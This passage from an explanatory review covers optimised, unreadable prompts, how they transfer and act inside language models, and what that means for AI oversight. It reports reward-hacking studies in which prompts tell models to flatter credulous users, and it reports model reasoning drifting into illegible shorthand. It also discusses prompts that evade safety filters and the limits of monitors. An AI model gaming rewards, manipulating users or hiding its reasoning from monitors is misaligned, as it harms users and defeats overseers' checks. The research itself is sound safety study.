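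Gibberish prompts were also poor at making a model do a specific thing. When the goal was to make Qwen3.5-27B always choose option A, they succeeded 56.7 per cent of the time, compared with 99.7 per cent for readable but irrelevant prompts.

Batorski and colleagues tested transfer with the readable prompts, moving those found for OLMo-3-7B to the two smallest models and to other benchmarks. They concluded that the prompts generally transfer poorly to both. The failure is clearer across benchmarks than across models. On the same benchmark, four of the six transferred scores are within about two points of what the new model gets with the prompt found for it, though Qwen3.5-0.8B falls from 53.2 to 37.8 on GSM8K. A prompt found for medical questions reduces OLMo-3-7B's own GSM8K score from 89.7 to 14.2, and Qwen3.5-0.8B's to 0.1. The output format probably explains much of this drop, since the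 medical questions are multiple-choice and the GSM8K problems need a number.

### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that the searches reward different things. AutoPrompt and RLPrompt reward any prompt that gets right answers from one model. Melamed and colleagues and Duan and colleagues both require a string that can replace a particular text, so the search has to preserve information that other models can also use.

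Newer models may simply be better at making sense of messy text, but they don't need instruction training to do it. Duan and colleagues also tested versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B without that training, giving them eight solved examples in ordinary English to show the answer format. Mistral solved 38 per cent of the garbled arithmetic problems, compared with 71 per cent of the originals, and Llama solved 42 per cent, compared with 87 per cent.

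Searching on several models seems to matter less. The evil twins came from a search on Vicuna-7B alone and still worked on most of the other models. AutoPrompt gained less than three points from searching on its best pair of models.

The original words that survive matter more. When Duan and colleagues kept them out of the search, the results were much worse. In Rakotonirina and colleagues' tests, the pair of models that transferred best also produced a higher share of real English words than BERT-base alone, 86.0 per cent compared with 81.7. Real words aren't enough, though, because BERT-base paired with GPT-2-medium produced 88.6 per cent and transferred hardly better than BERT-base alone.

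The odd tokens also contribute to a prompt's effect. When Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a marker for an unknown word, the effect of a garbled prompt generally changed more than that of an ordinary one. But they ran this test on the models used to search for the garbled prompts, so the odd tokens could be tuned to those models, and the recognisable words could account for most of the effect on other models.

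## Why do models respond to such prompts, and what does that mean for AI safety?

The most direct evidence on how unreadable prompts work comes from prompts found by methods other than RLPrompt. Two research groups analyzed prompts like the evil twins, the garbled stand-ins for ordinary text, using only models that process text from left to right. RLPrompt's classification prompts were mostly for RoBERTa, a masked model, and each had to work on a whole dataset, so the findings may apply to RLPrompt only in part.

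### What the individual tokens do

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, ran such searches on 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They also trained a small model on children's stories with a vocabulary of whole words, so that its prompts would contain no word fragments. They then removed one token at a time from each prompt and measured how much the model's output changed, using the same Kullback–Leibler divergence as the search.

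One token usually mattered far more than the rest. In the story model, a string of 19 mostly unrelated words starting "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" replaces "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." Removing the string's final full stop changes the output by 16.2, while removing "Bee", the next most influential token, changes it by only 2.8. But the full stop is also the most influential token in the ordinary sentence, at 14.8, followed by "Tom" at 7.7. A left-to-right model makes its next prediction at the position of the last token, which probably explains why that token has so much influence in both cases.

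Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024), in *Evil twins are not that evil*, used a stricter test. They collected 208 ten-token prompts, each of which made the model Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation word for word. They then deleted tokens while the continuation stayed exactly the same. Nearly three quarters of the prompts could lose at least one token, and about a fifth of all the tokens could be removed. The search probably included these tokens only because it had to fill ten positions. Digits, punctuation, code fragments and the like made up 47 per cent of the deleted tokens but only 24 per cent of those that remained.

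The last token of a prompt could almost never be removed, and it often makes sense as a lead-in to the continuation. One prompt includes "autoimmune" and "antibodies" among various fragments and ends with "they", and the model continues with "attack the body's own tissues." Rakotonirina and colleagues checked this pattern against the model's training text. Most pairs of neighbouring tokens inside the prompts never occur there, but the pair made up of a prompt's last token and the continuation's first token is typically about as common as pairs in ordinary writing.

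The researchers also replaced each remaining token with each of 10,000 common ones. Some tokens are fillers, which many unrelated tokens can replace without changing the output, even though deleting them changes it. Others are keywords, whose only substitutes are loosely related words, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Some replacements change the output in a sensible way. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one garbled prompt changed the end of the continuation from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". The order of the tokens also matters, because shuffling them usually destroyed the continuation even when the last one stayed in place.

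Some of RLPrompt's prompts fit this explanation. In classification, the prompt's last token comes directly before the blank, so an intensifier such as "Absolutely" can lead into the label word, much as "they" leads to "attack".

Removing tokens from ordinary text has similar effects. Rakotonirina and colleagues could remove 61 per cent of the tokens from Wikipedia passages without changing what the model wrote next, and what remained often read like a telegram. The passages averaged 39 tokens, so they had more that could be removed than the ten-token prompts did, and the two percentages aren't directly comparable. But the result suggests that unreadable prompts work through processes that also operate on normal writing. A model can respond to a few tokens and their local order while much of the surrounding grammar has no effect on its next words.

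### What happens inside the model

The unreadable prompts also contain rarer tokens than ordinary prompts. A set of prompts that used every token equally often would have a normalised entropy of 1. For Pythia-1.4B, the figure is 0.93 for the unreadable prompts and 0.80 for the original prompts. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models learn less about rare tokens in training, which may give these tokens a stronger signal during the search. A simpler possible explanation is that most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so a search that ignores frequency will pick many of them anyway.

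Melamed and colleagues tested whether models process unreadable prompts differently from ordinary ones by comparing activations, the numbers a model computes internally. At each layer, they selected the last-token activations that differed most, on average, between the two kinds of prompt. A simple classifier using only a few of these activations could tell the two kinds apart with high accuracy.

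It isn't clear what the classifiers detect. Similar classifiers did little better than chance at telling ordinary prompts from random ones, which is surprising because random tokens should look at least as unusual as optimised ones. The successful classifiers may partly be detecting the last token itself, which differs in three of the four example pairs of prompts that Melamed and colleagues print.

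Melamed and colleagues next set the most distinctive activations to zero and checked how much this changed the model's ten most likely next tokens. They expected a larger change for unreadable prompts. In most layers, the change was about the same for readable and unreadable prompts, and larger than when random activations were set to zero. So unreadable prompts can be identified from their activations, but this experiment gives no evidence that they work through a separate "gibberish pathway". Melamed and colleagues also cite Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni, who had found that optimised prompts tended to trigger distinct pathways in two models from the OPT family. The two findings are compatible, because a pattern of activity can be distinctive without producing the output.

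A comparison across layers also suggests that models process unreadable prompts somewhat differently from ordinary ones, even when the results are nearly the same. In models trained to follow instructions, the internal predictions for an unreadable prompt and its ordinary counterpart start out similar, diverge in the middle layers and converge sharply in the last few. The divergence is more informative than the final convergence, which is expected because the search selected the unreadable prompts for producing similar outputs.

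### A search that stays readable

If many odd tokens are by-products of the search, a different search might find prompts that are readable and work just as well. BayesPrompt, which uses probability to favour natural questions, comes close on readability. Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested whether it could find a question that would produce a given answer. They used 371 questions and answers and Llama-3.2-1B, a small model they had fine-tuned to answer such questions.

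The search begins with a readable question instead of random tokens. A second model, trained on text in reverse order, writes this question from the answer. The algorithm then proposes small edits, replacing, inserting or deleting a token or two at a time. It accepts a change from question q to question q′ with probability

min(1, [P(a, q′) · Q(q | q′)] / [P(a, q) · Q(q′ | q)]).

Here P(a, q) is the joint probability of the answer and the question, and Q is the probability of proposing an edit in the given direction. The rule usually rejects an edit that makes the pair much less probable, whether the edit makes the answer less likely or the English less natural. Because the rule accepts some edits that lower the probability, the search can move away from its starting point and produce a range of questions for the same answer.

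The resulting questions were more fluent than those from three other searches that started from random tokens, and a language model judge picked them as the most plausible in 329 of 371 cases. Much of this advantage comes from the starting point. When Nando Tezoh and colleagues gave the same kind of start to a gradient-guided search with a penalty on improbable text, its results became broadly comparable. BayesPrompt eventually accepts only about 2 per cent of its proposed edits.

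The model gave the right answer a slightly lower probability after BayesPrompt's readable questions than after the human ones. Garbled prompts from a search without the penalty raised that probability well above the human level. The readable questions can also lose the original meaning. For "who is the youngest formula 1 world champion", BayesPrompt produced "what is the most racing drivers worldwide today", and the answer listed beside it is Lewis Hamilton instead of Sebastian Vettel.

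BayesPrompt shows that a search can avoid gibberish, though the model is modestly less confident with the resulting prompts than with human questions. It doesn't show whether readable prompts can match the best unreadable ones, or whether the result would hold for RLPrompt's kind of problem, where one prompt has to raise accuracy over a whole dataset.

### Can people judge an input by reading it?

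One safety argument is that people who oversee models rely partly on reading their inputs, but if strings that people can't interpret can reliably change a model's behaviour, an overseer can read an input in full and still not know what it will do. In their ethics statement, Rakotonirina and colleagues, who cite RLPrompt among the earlier work on such prompts, take unreadable prompts as a sign that important aspects of how models respond to text are still outside people's control. In the evil twins paper, Melamed and colleagues warn that uninterpretable prompts could help people bypass a model's safety filters.

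The experiments on transfer and mechanism support the premise about strings, though mostly on small models and narrow tasks. The premise about overseers needs a qualification, because someone who can't tell what a gibberish string does can still see that it is strange and refuse to use it. Readable text with a hidden effect, like the prompt about Kubrick, is harder to notice, and in the tests of spurious prompts such text was far better than gibberish at forcing one answer. The argument is therefore stronger for the general gap between what a text means and how it affects a model than for gibberish in particular.

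A common reply is that many unreadable prompts are partly readable. *Evil twins are not that evil* reports a test in which its four authors labelled each token in their prompts as important or unimportant. The tokens they called important had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the others, so their intuitions were informative. But they could see the model's continuation while labelling. It is much easier to see why "autoimmune" matters once you know that the output is about the body attacking its own tissues. An overseer who has to approve an input in advance can't see the output.

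As another possible defence, Melamed and colleagues propose that a company running a model could train a simple classifier on the model's activations, which would give a warning before the model had finished processing a suspicious prompt. They tested their classifiers on prompts from one kind of search, and acknowledge that prompts from other kinds may behave differently. False alarms could also be a problem. If one input in 10,000 is an optimised string, a classifier that catches every such string but also flags 1 per cent of ordinary inputs would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. Even a correct alarm would show only that the string is unusual, so someone would still have to find out what it does.

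### Does text stay readable when only results count?

The other safety argument concerns text that models write to guide their own work, such as reasoning, notes and prompts. People can monitor a model by reading this text, but only while it remains readable. Training that rewards only the final result does not directly favor clear text, and RLPrompt's unreadable prompts are a small example of what it can produce. On this argument, the same kind of training could gradually make a model's own working text useless for monitoring.

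A reward that ignores clarity permits gibberish but doesn't require it, so it doesn't follow that optimized prompts will become unreadable. In RLPrompt's own test on rewriting reviews, the best manual prompt practically tied with the best learned one. The result of a search also depends on where it starts and how it generates new candidates.

*Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, updated June 2026) provides the best evidence for this reply. Biddulph and Carroll studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its reward instead of doing what its designers intended. They used GEPA, which improves a system prompt without changing the task model's weights. GEPA runs the task model on many examples, scores the responses, and shows the examples, responses and scores to a second language model, which writes a revised prompt. GEPA repeats this cycle and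 keeps the prompts that score highest.

Biddulph and Carroll built three settings with deliberate flaws in the reward:

- In Hinted MMLU, half of a set of multiple-choice questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The reward favoured following the hint when there was one and answering correctly otherwise.
- In Targeted Sycophancy, simulated users asked about false or speculative ideas. The reward favoured agreeing with users who had previously followed AI advice uncritically, but not with sceptical ones.
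- In Word Chain, the model linked words through familiar phrases, such as "rock and roll" and "roll the dice", and then criticised its own answer. Admitting a flaw could lower its score, so the reward favoured false confidence.

Biddulph and Carroll report that across all three settings, a "significant majority" of the GEPA prompts that caused frequent reward hacking described the strategy in plain English. One prompt from Targeted Sycophancy divided users into "The Skeptic" and "The Believer", explained how to recognise each from records of past conversations, and instructed the model to debunk the sceptic's suspicions and validate the believer's.

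For comparison, the researchers trained models on the same rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. At similar rates of hacking, these models mentioned the strategy less consistently in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. In Targeted Sycophancy, the models very rarely mentioned treating users differently based on how trusting the users were.

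This comparison somewhat favours prompts. A system prompt has to state a policy for every case, while a chain of thought deals with one case at a time. Biddulph and Carroll also chose settings where a model can exploit the reward without reasoning about it in writing, so monitoring the reasoning should be weakest there.

A readable prompt is also easier to correct. When another language model deleted the instructions that described the exploit, hacking generally fell and performance on the intended task rose. But the deletions sometimes left readable phrases that encouraged hacking without describing it. In Targeted Sycophancy, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model support users' delusions, although it didn't mention agreeing with anyone. In the multiple-choice setting, some hints took the form of a fake grading script, and telling the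 model that it was "a logic engine" for interacting with such scripts made it copy their answers more often.

GEPA has other limits as a way of exposing bad strategies. If a model already exploits the reward without being told to, the prompt need not mention the exploit. In two of the three settings, none of GEPA's prompts earned as much reward as changing the weights did. Giving GEPA examples from a model trained with reinforcement learning closed part of the gap, but some strategies may be hard to put into words. There is also little theory to rely on. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares reward hacking through weights, selection among outputs and prompts, and doesn't assume that the guarantees known for selection also hold for edited prompts.

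GEPA uses a language model to write its prompts, and RLPrompt's policy network was mostly a language model too. But RLPrompt updated that network thousands of times on reward alone, while GEPA asks a model that already writes ordinary English to propose a few large revisions. Biddulph and Carroll never saw a completely uninterpretable prompt from GEPA, and don't expect one unless someone trains the prompt-writing model to produce it. They also suggest improving that model with reinforcement learning. If its reward depended only on how well the prompts worked, the model would face some of the same pressure as RLPrompt's network, and their results don't show whether it would keep writing ordinary English.

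Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports something like the feared drift, with illegible reasoning in a few training environments during long tasks. Belshaw, in *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, reproduces an extract in which the model seems to plan moves in a card game, mixing arrows, suit symbols, skulls and invented shorthand with English words such as "OVERLAP" and "UNAVOIDABLE". The model typically returned to a more normal style shortly before using a tool or answering a person. Anthropic's automated review of several hundred thousand transcripts found little sign of deception and no clear evidence of unexpected coherent goals. Belshaw suspects that the shorthand is closer to compression than to a private language. RLPrompt can't explain this shorthand, because the model produced it as output, whereas RLPrompt searches for prompts by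 their effect on a frozen model. But the shorthand shows that training can lead a model to reason in text that people struggle to read, even if it writes clearly when it addresses them.
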